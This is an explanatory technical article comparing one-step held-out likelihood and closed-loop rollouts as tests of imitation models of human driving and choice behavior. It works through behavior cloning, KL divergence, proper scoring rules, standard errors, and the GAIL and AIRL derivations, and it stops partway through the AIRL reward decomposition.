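# One-Step Held-Out Likelihood and Closed-Loop Rollouts as Tests of Imitation Models

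## Two ways to test a model of human behavior

A model of human behavior is a program that takes a description of a situation and predicts what a person will do. Engineers use such models to simulate realistic traffic for testing self-driving software before it is used on real roads. Psychologists use them to study how people learn and choose. Both fields commonly test these models in two ways. One is to measure how much probability the model gives to what a person did at each moment in a recording. The other is to let the model act on its own for a while and compare its behavior with human behavior. The two tests can rank the same models in opposite orders, and researchers disagree about which ranking to believe.

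### One driver, ten times a second

The public Next-Generation Simulation (NGSIM) recordings include 45 minutes of traffic on about 640 metres of US Highway 101 in Los Angeles, with vehicles tracked ten times a second. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kuefler, Morton and colleagues, 2017) describes models of human drivers trained on these recordings and on similar ones from Interstate 80. Its set-up, applied to a single driver on Highway 101, is a convenient example for defining terms.

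In this set-up, the car's state, s, is a list of 51 numbers, updated every tenth of a second. They give the car's speed and size, its position in the lane, the curve of the road, and the distance and relative speed of whatever lies in each of 20 directions around it, along with three warning flags for a collision, leaving the road and driving backwards. In each state the driver takes an action, a, which is an acceleration and a rate of turn. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and the actions a human took in them, so ten seconds of driving yield a hundred state-action pairs.

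A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. It must use probabilities because the same person may act differently in the same situation. The policies of Kuefler and colleagues output the center and width of one bell curve for acceleration and another for turn rate.

Held-out data are demonstrations that the modeler excludes from training and uses only to test the model. Holding out whole drivers is safer than holding out individual frames, because two frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, and a model trained on one has in effect trained on the other. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) did the equivalent for psychology experiments in *Centaur*, training a language model on the choices of 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and testing it on the remaining 10 percent.

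### Direct and reward-based models

A direct behavior model maps states to action probabilities without any account of what the driver is trying to achieve. The standard case is behavior cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning. The training program adjusts the parameters θ of the policy so that the recorded actions become as probable as possible, by minimizing the loss

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(a_t | s_t).

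The one-step loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded action, averaged over the N recorded moments. Each moment contributes separately, and what happens to the car after the action does not affect the loss.

A reward-based model explains behavior with a learned reward, a number for each state and action, and chooses actions that pursue that reward. For a driver, the reward might be high for holding a steady speed in the middle of the lane and very low for a collision. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers such a reward from demonstrations. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) describes IRL as finding a cost (a reward with the sign flipped) under which the human's behavior does better than every alternative. Reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error and usually in a simulator, then turns the reward into a policy. Many IRL algorithms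 repeat that procedure each time they revise the reward, which takes a great deal of computation.

Adversarial imitation is a method related to IRL that scales to large problems. It runs the current policy in a simulator and trains a classifier to distinguish the policy's state-action pairs from the human's. The policy is then trained with a reward for pairs that the classifier misclassifies as human, and the process repeats. The main methods are generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). The learned reward is defined even in states that no human in the recording visited. Kuefler and colleagues consider this an advantage because a car nudged toward the lane boundary can still steer back to the center. However, the recording has no examples in such states to check whether the reward is correct there.

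### The one-step test

The test by one-step held-out likelihood runs as follows.

1. Put the model in the first recorded state of a held-out demonstration.
2. Read off the probability it gives to the action the human took there, and take the logarithm.
3. Move to the next recorded state, whatever the model would have done.
4. Continue to the end of the recording and average the logarithms.

The loss for each recorded action is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 nats, 0.5 gives 0.693, and 0.01 gives 4.605. The loss is zero at probability 1 and infinite at probability 0, so the model's total loss is infinite if it assigned probability 0 to even one recorded action.

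People are not fully predictable, and so even a perfect model has a cost above zero. Suppose that in some traffic situation drivers stay in their lane nine times out of ten and change lanes once. A model with exactly these probabilities has an average cost of 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats. Model A, which puts 0.8 on staying and 0.2 on changing, averages 0.362. Model B, with 0.99 and 0.01, averages 0.470. The excess over the unavoidable 0.325 is the KL divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another:

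KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)],

where p is the human distribution and q the model's. It comes to 0.037 nats for A and about 0.14 for B. Anyone who merely counted how often the model's favorite action matched the driver's would have scored both models at 90 percent and missed the difference. Model B does a little better than A whenever a driver stays in the lane (a cost of 0.010 nats against 0.223), but much worse on the rare lane change (4.605 against 1.609), and on average the second effect outweighs the first.

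The KL divergence is not symmetric. If p is the model's distribution and q is the human's, the divergence becomes 0.044 for A and 0.071 for B, and B no longer looks nearly as bad. The human-first direction heavily penalizes a model that leaves out something people do, while the model-first direction heavily penalizes one that does things people rarely do.

Acceleration and turn rate are continuous, so a driving policy gives a probability density, and its average log-likelihood can be above zero. Two models can still be compared as long as both score the same quantities in the same units. Many driving benchmarks that test models on recorded states do not use likelihood, and instead measure the distance between the path the model predicts and the path the human took. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that such metrics often penalize valid alternatives.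 For example, if a driver could reasonably have passed an obstacle on either side, a model that chose the side the human did not take gets a bad score. A likelihood test allows the model to assign probability to both sides, so evidence against distance scores is not automatically evidence against likelihood.

### The closed-loop test

In a closed-loop rollout the model's own actions determine the states it faces next.

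1. Set the simulator to a recorded state, with every vehicle in its recorded place and at its recorded speed.
2. Sample an action from the policy.
3. Let the simulator move the car and compute the new state.
4. Repeat from the new state until the time is up.
5. Do this many times from many starting points, and compare the resulting traffic with the recording.

Kuefler and colleagues simulated each of 1,000 ten-second scenes 20 times, ending a run early if the car crashed, left the road or went into reverse. They measured the gap between simulated and recorded position and speed over time, and the KL divergence between the simulated and real distributions of quantities such as speed, acceleration and turn rate. They also tracked lane changes, collisions, hard braking and time off the road. Rollout fidelity is how closely rollouts resemble human behavior on stated measures like these, and a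 model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

A closed-loop rollout must feed the model's output back to it at every step. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a public competition in traffic simulation that asked for 32 simulated futures of each scene, each eight seconds long at ten steps a second, with up to 128 road users. At each step, the model had to take in the updated scene, including its own previous output. The rules excluded any program that generates all eight seconds at once from the opening frames, even though its output looks like a rollout.

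They also scored the entries by a kind of likelihood. They built histograms of speed, distance to other objects and similar quantities from the 32 simulated futures, then computed how probable the real values were under those histograms. So a closed-loop test can use likelihood too. The two tests differ in that the states come from the human's driving in the one-step test and from the model's driving in the closed-loop test.

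Researchers use several names for this distinction. In driving research, a test on recorded states is usually called "open-loop". Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) use the terms offline and online evaluation in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. Subosits, Lee and colleagues (2024) refer to open-loop and closed-loop similarity to a human racing driver in *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver*. Binz and colleagues use "open-loop" for the opposite case, simulations in which the model receives its own earlier responses as input.

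### A car edging toward the shoulder

A cloned policy might steer slightly too far to the right, so that each action leaves the car two centimeters off. No single prediction looks bad. The one-step test resets the car to the driver's true position every tenth of a second, so the errors never add up. In a rollout, the car continues from wherever the policy left it. If nothing corrects the drift, after a hundred steps the car is two meters to the right and probably on the shoulder.

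It may get there sooner, because the policy's predictions can worsen on the way. Human drivers seldom edge toward the shoulder, so the recordings contain few examples of how to steer back from it. Covariate shift is the difference between the states a model was trained on and those it meets when it acts. Compounding error is the growth of small action errors over a rollout, as each one changes the states that follow. Each makes the other worse, because an error carries the car into a less familiar state, where the next error is likely to be larger. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trace the problem to an assumption behind most supervised learning, that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A policy that acts breaks this assumption, since its predictions affect its future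 inputs.

Two policies with the same average one-step error can drift different distances from the human's path. Codevilla and colleagues observe that errors that vary at random from one moment to the next may only make the car wobble around that path, while a steady bias to one side ends in a crash.

### What is in dispute

Suppose one model assigns higher probability to held-out human actions, while another produces rollouts that look more like real traffic. Which is the better model of human behavior?

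This is a different question from which model drives better, although work on self-driving cars often treats the two together. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a paper on flaws in a driving benchmark, calls closed-loop evaluation the more faithful measure of driving quality, which is what matters for a self-driving car. A model of people should also reproduce their lapses. Montali and colleagues define realism as a match with the full distribution of human behavior, and note that a simulated car can get a perfect collision record by standing still.

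One position is that models should be judged by held-out likelihood, because the recorded actions are the direct evidence about the person and the test uses all of them without relying on a simulator. The opposing position is that models should be judged by rollouts, because a model of behavior should be able to produce that behavior. Psychologists face the same choice. Binz and colleagues compare their model with its rivals by held-out likelihood, then run it on its own responses and call this "a much stronger test". Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, list simulation and model comparison as separate uses of a model, and *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* gives them complementary roles. Treating the two as complementary is sensible as long as their results agree.

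The two sides disagree on four points. The most basic is the mathematical question of whether small one-step errors guarantee faithful rollouts. If they did, the likelihood test would cover both needs. The answer depends on how fast errors can compound and whether the policy can recover from them.

The evidence is mixed on how often rankings reverse between the two tests in practice. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that earlier work by a team at Waymo found a regular relation between the two kinds of score within one family of model architectures, and that the relation did not hold across families.

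Defenders of likelihood also doubt rollout scores because a rollout tests the model and the simulator together. In log replay, the simplest setup, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the model does. Kuefler and colleagues used log replay with emergency braking added, and they warn that their collision counts were artificially high because the surrounding cars did not always respond properly. *DriveE2E* (2025), which presents another log-replay benchmark, notes that traffic controlled by an algorithm does react but may be unstable or unrealistic.

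A fair comparison of direct and reward-based models has to satisfy the last point, because each family has a test that resembles its own training. Behavior cloning maximizes the likelihood of recorded actions, and the one-step test measures the same quantity on different drivers. GAIL learns from rollouts in a simulator, and Kuefler and colleagues ran their closed-loop evaluation in an environment identical to the one where they trained the GAIL policies. The cloned policies had never acted in that environment before the test.

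## The case for judging models by held-out likelihood

A model's scores at the separate moments of a recording add up to its score for the whole recording, which can be proved in a few lines. Defenders of the one-step test use this fact to answer the common complaint that the test judges single moments and misses how behavior unfolds over time.

### From single steps to whole trips

Let τ be a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2 and so on up to step T. When a policy π drives, the probability of τ is the probability of the starting state, times the probability of each new state given the state and action before it (the dynamics), times the probability of each action:

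p_π(τ) = p(s_1) · Π p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) · Π π(a_t | s_t).

Bitzer, Cimurs and colleagues, in *Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models*, factor the behavior of highway traffic in this way. Logarithms turn the products into sums:

log p_π(τ) = log p(s_1) + Σ log p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) + Σ log π(a_t | s_t).

The starting state and the world's response to a given action do not depend on the model. Only the last sum does, and it is the one-step score before averaging. So the model with the higher average one-step likelihood also gives the complete recorded trips a higher probability. A lead of 0.02 nats per step adds up to 2 nats over a 100-step trip, which makes the whole trip about 7.4 times as probable under the better model. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) uses the same fact to interpret behavior cloning as maximum likelihood estimation of the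 expert's distribution over whole trajectories. Even *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), which favors another training method when the expert's feedback is noisy, includes this identity.

The sum also has a meaning as a distance. Let π_H be the human's own policy, and let E_H stand for an average over trips that the human drives. A model's expected shortfall is the amount by which its log-probability falls below that of π_H. Added up over a trip, it is

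KL(p_H ‖ p_π) = E_H [ log p_H(τ) − log p_π(τ) ]

= E_H [ Σ ( log π_H(a_t | s_t) − log π(a_t | s_t) ) ]

= Σ E_H [ KL( π_H(·|s_t) ‖ π(·|s_t) ) ].

The first line applies the definition of KL divergence to whole trips. The second follows because the starting-state and dynamics terms cancel, and the third averages over the human's possible actions in each state. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves the identity for any two policies, and *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) applies it to the gap between an expert and a cloned policy. The shortfall from the human's policy, summed over steps, therefore equals the KL divergence from human trajectories to model trajectories.

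The car that edges toward the shoulder might have a policy that matches the human's bell curve for steering except that its center is a tenth of a standard deviation too far right. The KL divergence between two bell curves of equal width is half the squared offset in standard deviations, so the divergence here is 0.005 nats per step, or 0.5 nats over 100 steps. The one-step test therefore detects the steady drift, but it gives the same 0.5 nats for equally large errors that alternate between left and right and only make the car wobble. Working out how many meters of drift a given number of nats permits is a separate mathematical problem.

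The test is also limited as a measure of a model's absolute quality. *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) writes the divergence as the expected one-step loss minus the entropy of the first policy, which here is the human's. Even a perfect model would have a loss equal to that entropy, because human behavior is unpredictable, and nobody knows its value for real drivers. The test can therefore show that one model is 0.02 nats closer to the human than another, but not how far either is from the human.

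### The condition on the dynamics

The cancellation requires the same dynamics on both sides. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states that both trajectory distributions must combine a policy with the true system dynamics. On a highway the dynamics include the other drivers, so if the modeled car cuts in, the simulator has to make the car behind brake as often and as hard as a real driver would.

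When the simulator is wrong, the divergence between real and simulated trips includes a second sum, the average of log p_true(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) − log p_sim(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) over human driving. This sum is the same for every model in the same simulator, so it doesn't change how the models rank. But the one-step shortfall no longer measures the whole divergence. In log replay the divergence can be infinite, because a replayed car has probability zero of reacting in ways that real drivers do.

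A model can come closer to meeting the condition by controlling every vehicle in the scene. The policy of Bitzer and colleagues outputs a joint action for all of them, and each action is a change of position. The dynamics are then just geometry, and the policy predicts how other drivers react, so the likelihood test can score those predictions.

### A score that the true model wins

The second argument concerns the logarithm itself. A scoring rule assigns a number to a stated probability distribution, given the event that then occurred. Gneiting and Raftery give the standard account of such rules in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; journal version 2007). They call a rule proper if no distribution has a better expected score than the true one, and strictly proper if every other distribution has a worse expected score.

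For two actions the proof is short. Suppose a driver stays in the lane with probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, and the model states q. The expected log score is

f(q) = p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

and its slope is

f′(q) = p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / [q(1 − q)].

The slope is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so f has a single peak, at q = p. Hedging and overconfidence therefore both worsen the expected score. For example, when p = 0.9, a model that hedges with q = 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.693 nats, against 0.325 for the true model.

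Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property. One example is the probability that the model gave to the recorded action, without the logarithm. With p = 0.9, a model that reported the true probabilities would score 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 on average, while a model that gave lane changes zero probability would score 0.90. Gneiting and Raftery tested such a score on 16,015 records of sea-level pressure forecasts in the Pacific Northwest. Each record held five forecasts, which were usually too close together, with a typical error of 3.30 millibars and a typical spread of 2.13. For each scoring rule, they found the factor for rescaling the spread that gave the best score. Under four strictly proper rules, the best factors were between 1.62 and 2.41, so the spread needed widening. Under the score without the logarithm, the best factor was a twentieth, which would have removed nearly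 all the uncertainty from forecasts that were already overconfident.

The largest of those factors, 2.41, came from the log score. Gneiting and Raftery attribute this to its harsh penalty for events to which a forecast assigned low probability, which makes it very sensitive to extreme cases. In traffic recordings, a single tracking error that looks like an impossible swerve could add more to a model's loss than hundreds of ordinary steps. Defenders of likelihood can cap or trim such losses, but the score is then no longer strictly proper.

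A driving model outputs a separate distribution for each state, so the two-action proof has to be extended. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews a theorem that does this. Under a strictly proper rule, a model achieves the best expected score, averaged over states, only if it matches the true conditional distribution in essentially every state that occurs. In the one-step test, those are the states people drive into, and the theorem doesn't constrain the model in any others.

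### No simulator, no chosen statistics, no weights

The one-step test needs only a recording and a policy that can output probabilities. Closed-loop scoring requires many more decisions, which the Waymo challenge illustrates well because its designers started from likelihood. Montali and colleagues' ideal measure is the average negative log-probability of the recorded future under the simulator, given the recorded past. They explain that they don't compute it because entrants submit only samples, and a recorded scene has too many dimensions to estimate its probability from samples.

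Their substitute, the histogram score built from 32 simulated futures, uses nine measurements: four of speed and acceleration, three of spacing and collisions, and two of position relative to the road edge. They combine the nine likelihoods using hand-set weights that count collisions and road departures double. They also treat the time steps as independent, so that a model doesn't have to brake at the same instant as the recorded driver. As a result, an entry that copies the recorded future exactly scores 0.722, not 1. The procedure remains in use. *ECoSim* (2026) describes the same nine features and 32 samples, and *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) notes that the nine components replace a single likelihood over full trajectories.

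Neither obstacle exists for a policy that assigns explicit probabilities to its actions. The chain rule gives the exact probability of a whole recording, however many dimensions it has, and Montali and colleagues acknowledge that some models produce likelihoods directly. If such a model controls every road user, the ideal score that the challenge approximates is the one-step score summed over the recording. This is probably the best argument for held-out likelihood, because it starts from a definition of realism that the designers of a closed-loop test wrote.

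Measuring likelihood also takes less compute than running rollouts. The challenge's validation set has 44,097 scenes of 80 steps each. Running 32 rollouts per scene takes about 113 million simulated steps, and the steps within each rollout must run in order. The one-step test needs about 3.5 million evaluations, which can run in any order because the recording supplies every state in advance. *UniMM* (2025) reports using only a subset of the validation scenes for its exploratory experiments because evaluating the rollout metrics on all of them required a lot of compute.

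The claim that held-out likelihood needs no simulator has an exception, however. Traffic recordings contain positions but not actions, so researchers have to infer the actions. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) search for the steering and acceleration that would have moved a simplified simulation of a car along the recorded path. If the simulated car handles differently from the real one, the inferred actions are slightly wrong in both the training and test data.

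### How certain is a lead?

A small lead per step can look decisive when summed over tens of thousands of recorded steps. Gneiting and Raftery point out that, for two models fixed before the test, the summed difference in log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the amount by which the data should shift the odds between them. A lead of 0.02 nats per step over 20,000 steps sums to 400 nats, which would shift the odds by a factor of e^400. But this calculation is based on the assumption that one of the two models produced the recordings, and neither did. A modeler usually wants to know whether the lead would hold up with other drivers, and the standard error of the lead is more relevant to that question.

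Suppose the 20,000 steps come from M = 200 trips of n = 100 steps each. At every step, we subtract one model's log-probability from the other's. Both models face the same recorded states, so the difficulty they share largely cancels out. Let the per-step differences have a mean of 0.02 nats and a standard deviation of σ = 0.5. If the steps were independent, the standard error would be 0.5/√20,000 = 0.0035, and the lead would be more than five standard errors.

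Steps of one trip are not independent. A model that misjudges a cautious driver at one moment will probably misjudge the same driver a tenth of a second later. If ρ is the correlation between the differences at any two steps of the same trip, the standard error becomes

SE = σ/√(Mn) · √(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.2, the second factor is √20.8, or about 4.6. The 20,000 steps then contain about as much information as 960 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 0.016. The lead is now only 1.2 standard errors, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.012 to 0.052, so chance could easily account for it.

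In practice, the analyst can avoid estimating ρ by averaging the difference within each trip and treating the 200 averages as the data. Their standard deviation in this example is 0.228, which again gives a standard error of 0.228/√200 = 0.016. Recording more often would barely help, because even infinitely many steps per trip would reduce the standard error only to 0.0158. Halving the standard error takes four times as many trips. Waghmare and Ziegel list several formal tests for differences between scores, including one by Diebold and Mariano.

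Trips can also be related. Drivers recorded in the same 45 minutes on Highway 101 sit in the same traffic jam. The Waymo scenes are nine-second windows, often overlapping, cut from 20-second recordings. In such cases the sensible unit is the stretch of time or the original recording. Lu and colleagues take a related precaution by putting all of a vehicle's trips from one day in either the training set or the test set.

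### The advantage of behavior cloning

A cloned policy has an advantage on the one-step test because its training optimizes the quantity the test measures. According to Lu and colleagues, inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation instead try to match the human's occupancy measure, the share of time spent in each state-action pair.

A policy trained for that purpose may choose the right typical action and still have the wrong spread. If its bell curve has the right center but half the human's width, it loses 0.81 nats per step, and at twice the width it loses 0.32. Either loss would be much larger than the differences discussed above. A reward-based model has a further disadvantage because someone must first convert its reward into action probabilities, for instance by making higher-value actions more likely. If the conversion is poor, even a good reward can score badly.

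Defenders of likelihood give two reasons why it is fair to test cloned policies on the score they were trained on. First, the test uses new drivers, so a policy that had memorized the habits of its training drivers would score poorly. Second, the score is strictly proper, which means that the human's own policy gets the best possible expected score. Supporters of reward-based models can also fit their rewards by maximum likelihood.

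Both answers are sound but limited. Testing on held-out drivers guards against memorizing particular people, but the test states are still ones that people reached, so the score barely reflects how a policy behaves after its own mistakes. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) equates behavior cloning with minimizing the KL divergence between distributions over whole trajectories, but also calls covariate shift a well-known problem of cloning in practice.

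Propriety is also less informative about imperfect models than it may seem. It guarantees only that the true policy ranks first, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* likewise assumes that the true policy is among the candidates when it derives convergence to the expert's trajectories. With real drivers, all the candidates are wrong. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. This happens with the earlier lane-change models, which put 0.8 (model A) and 0.99 (model B) on an action with a true probability of 0.9. The log score preferred A. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), is also strictly proper, but it prefers B, with a shortfall of 0.0081 against 0.0100. Choosing the log score therefore means treating B's error, which is to give a rare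 action too little probability, as the worse one.

This preference matters most when a model acts on its own. Suppose one policy matches the human's exactly, except that at each step it has a 1 percent chance of doing something no human would do. Its expected log-likelihood is lower than the human policy's by −ln 0.99, or about 0.010 nats per step. A second policy never does such things, but its bell curve is 15 percent too wide, so it falls short by 0.018 nats per step and scores worse on the likelihood test. Yet over ten seconds of driving, at ten steps per second, the first policy does something no human would do in 63 percent of its runs.

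## The case for judging models by closed-loop rollouts

Engineers mostly build driver models to run them, so a model that does something inhuman in most of its runs is of little use, even if it has the better likelihood score. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe et al., 2020) describes the usual purpose, which is to test automated vehicles in simulation. Testing on real roads is slow, expensive and potentially dangerous, and is unlikely on its own to provide a statistically significant case that a vehicle is safe. Simulation could fill the gap, but only if the simulated drivers around the vehicle behave like people.

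An automated vehicle may fail to merge into dense traffic if its software assumes that no one will react to it. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving*, therefore simulate how traffic would respond to each maneuver the vehicle might make, with a learned driver model controlling every surrounding car. Here too, the rollout is the only output anyone uses. A survey of training methods, *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, calls behavior cloning the dominant approach for automated vehicles and sees a fundamental gap between its training on recorded moments and its use in closed loop. The one-step test has the same gap because it also scores the model on recorded moments.

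### Situations that recordings lack

Recordings of human driving contain very few near-accidents. Suppose that one recorded step in 10,000 is a near-accident, and that a model gives the driver's evasive action a probability about 150 times too low. This error of 5 nats on the step adds only 0.0005 nats to the average loss. In the earlier example with 200 trips, the standard error of the difference between two models was 0.016 nats, about 30 times larger, so the one-step test would almost certainly miss the flaw.

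A rollout could quickly reveal that a model has not learned to take evasive action. If human drivers needed to take it on one step in 10,000, but the model's own small errors bring it into near-accidents on one step in 100, the model has far more chances to fail, and its failures show up as crashes. The rollout still cannot show whether a successful recovery looks human, because there are few human recoveries for comparison. But the crash rate is informative by itself, since real drivers hardly ever crash.

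Averages over many rollouts can also hide rare failures. In *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving*, Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues (2022) looked for difficult scenes by simulating a driving policy on recorded scenes, having people mark realistic collisions and close calls, and training a classifier to predict which other scenes would produce them. They could then test policies separately on the scenes to which the classifier gave high scores.

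### Matching the human on every cost

The argument for rollouts also has a mathematical form, based on the occupancy measure. For trips of T steps, a policy's share of time in each state-action pair is

ρ_π(s,a) = (1/T) Σ_t P(s_t = s, a_t = a | π),

where the sum runs over the steps of the trip. Ho and Ermon use a version for endless trips that gives step t the weight γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, so that later steps count less. Their weights do not add up to 1, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues multiply by 1 − γ to turn the result back into a share.

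Let c(s,a) be any cost that depends on the state and action at one step. The expected total over a trip is

E_π [ Σ_t c(s_t, a_t) ] = Σ_t Σ_{s,a} P(s_t = s, a_t = a | π) c(s,a)

= T Σ_{s,a} ρ_π(s,a) c(s,a).

The first line writes out the expectation, and the second sums over time steps before summing over state-action pairs. The result depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure. For instance, let c be 1 when the driver brakes hard and 0 otherwise. If hard braking makes up 0.2 percent of the occupancy measure, a 100-step trip has 0.2 hard-braking steps on average, whatever else the policy does.

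A model with the same occupancy measure as a human driver has the same expected total for every per-step cost, including collisions, fuel use, distance from the lane center and costs nobody has thought to measure. The analyst does not need to know what the driver cares about, as long as it is a sum over steps.

Older methods required some knowledge of the driver's cost function. Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain that apprenticeship learning aims for a policy that performs no worse than the human under any cost function in a chosen class, usually weighted sums of hand-picked features. If the driver's true cost function lies outside that class, the guarantee no longer holds. Matching the occupancy measure removes the need to choose a class.

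No model matches exactly, however, so the size of the remaining gap matters. For costs between 0 and 1, the model's average cost per step differs from the human's by at most the total variation distance, which is half the sum of |ρ_π(s,a) − ρ_H(s,a)| over all pairs, where ρ_H is the human's occupancy measure. *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models* (2021) uses a bound of this kind to justify approximate matching. The bound is weak for rare events, because even a distance of 0.01 allows an extra cost of 1 on one step in 100, or once every ten seconds of driving. A good rollout test must therefore count crashes separately. In one comparison by Konstantinidis and colleagues, a cloned policy and an AIRL policy had similar average position errors after ten seconds, but the cloned cars crashed about 16 times as often.

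### From inverse reinforcement learning to GAIL

GAIL trains a policy to match the human's occupancy measure. Ho and Ermon derived it from maximum-causal-entropy IRL, a form of IRL that prefers policies that remain as random as the evidence allows. Their regularized version chooses the cost function c that maximizes

−ψ(c) + min_π ( −H(π) + E_π[c(s,a)] ) − E_H[c(s,a)].

Here E_π and E_H are expected totals over trips by the model and the human, and H(π) = E_π[−log π(a|s)] is the causal entropy, a measure of how random the policy's actions are. The minimum is the lowest cost any policy could achieve, with a bonus for randomness. Subtracting the human's cost favors cost functions that give the human a low cost and the alternatives high costs. The regularizer ψ(c) penalizes cost functions the modeler considers unsuitable.

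A modeler could find this cost function and then run reinforcement learning on it to get a policy. Ho and Ermon proved that the two stages together give the policy that minimizes

−H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_H),

where ψ*, the convex conjugate of ψ, measures the gap between the two occupancy measures. With a constant ψ, the resulting policy matches the human's occupancy exactly. The cost function works like a set of prices. If a policy spends more time than the human in some state-action pair, raising the price of that pair increases the policy's relative cost without limit. Only a policy with no excess anywhere avoids this, and since the shares add up to 1, it has no shortfall anywhere either.

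Exact matching is impractical with a finite recording. Most state-action pairs never occur in the data, and the policy would have to avoid all of them. Ho and Ermon therefore chose a regularizer that leads to a softer objective:

min_π max_D E_π[log D(s,a)] + E_H[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π).

D is a classifier whose output is the estimated probability that a pair came from the model and not from the human. The weight λ sets the bonus for randomness, and Ho and Ermon used zero on all but one of their tasks. For a given policy, the best classifier is D = ρ_π/(ρ_π + ρ_H). Substituting it into the objective, with occupancies that add up to 1, gives

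KL(ρ_π ‖ m) + KL(ρ_H ‖ m) − 2 ln 2 − λH(π), with m = (ρ_π + ρ_H)/2.

Ho and Ermon call the sum of the two KL terms the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero only when the occupancies are equal.

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and collect its state-action pairs.
2. Adjust the classifier so that it better separates these pairs from the human ones.
3. Give each of the policy's pairs the reward −log D(s,a).
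4. Make an action more likely if high rewards followed it, and less likely if low rewards did.
5. Return to step 1 with the new policy.

Step 4 uses trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far the policy can change in one update. Suppose a human spends 3 percent of the time in some state-action pair and the model spends 1 percent. The best classifier outputs 0.25, and the reward is 1.39. If the percentages are reversed, the classifier outputs 0.75 and the reward is 0.29. When the occupancies match, the reward is 0.69 for every pair, so changing the policy would not increase its reward.

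Baram, Anschel and Mannor (2016), in *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, rewrite the best classifier in a way that shows how it differs from the one-step test:

D(s,a) = 1 / (1 + [π_H(a|s)/π(a|s)] · [ρ_H(s)/ρ_π(s)]).

The action ratio compares how the human and the model act in a state, and the state ratio compares how often they are in it. If a car near the shoulder steers just as a human would from that position, the action ratio is 1. But if the model is there nine times as often as people are, the state ratio is 1/9, D is 0.9 and the reward falls to 0.11. Step 4 passes the low reward back to the earlier actions that brought the car there. The one-step test scores only actions, and only in states where the human was.

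Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 percent of the demonstrator's score, while behavior cloning never exceeded 60 percent on the humanoid. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, in which a jointed arm reaches for a target. The demonstrators were trained programs and the score measured task performance, so these results show how skilled the imitators were more than how closely they resembled the demonstrators. GAIL needed about as much simulation as it took to train the demonstrators on the true reward.

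### How AIRL recovers a reward

GAIL's classifier is not a useful account of what the driver wants. Once the policy matches the human, the classifier outputs 0.5 for every pair, so it no longer distinguishes good actions from bad ones. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem by restricting the classifier to the form

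D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / [exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)].

In AIRL, D is the probability that the pair came from the human, the opposite of Ho and Ermon's convention. The program knows π(a|s), since it is the policy it is training, and learns only the function f. The reward for the policy is

log D(s,a) − log(1 − D(s,a)) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s).

The average of −log π(a|s) is the policy's entropy, so the policy maximizes f plus a bonus for randomness. Maximum-causal-entropy IRL assumes the human is solving this same problem, with f as the reward.

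When the policy matches the human, D is again 0.5 everywhere. With the restricted form, exp f(s,a) then equals π_H(a|s), so f(s,a) = log π_H(a|s). For a driver who stays in the lane nine times out of ten and otherwise changes lanes, f is −0.105 for staying and −2.303 for changing. The true model gets these same log-probabilities on the one-step test. Fu and colleagues identify f with the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's overall prospects in that state.

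An advantage includes the consequences of actions in the training environment, so it can mislead if the environment changes. Demonstrations alone cannot remove this ambiguity. For any function Φ, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where s′ is the next state, leaves the best policy unchanged because the additions largely cancel over a trip. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two learned parts:

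f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

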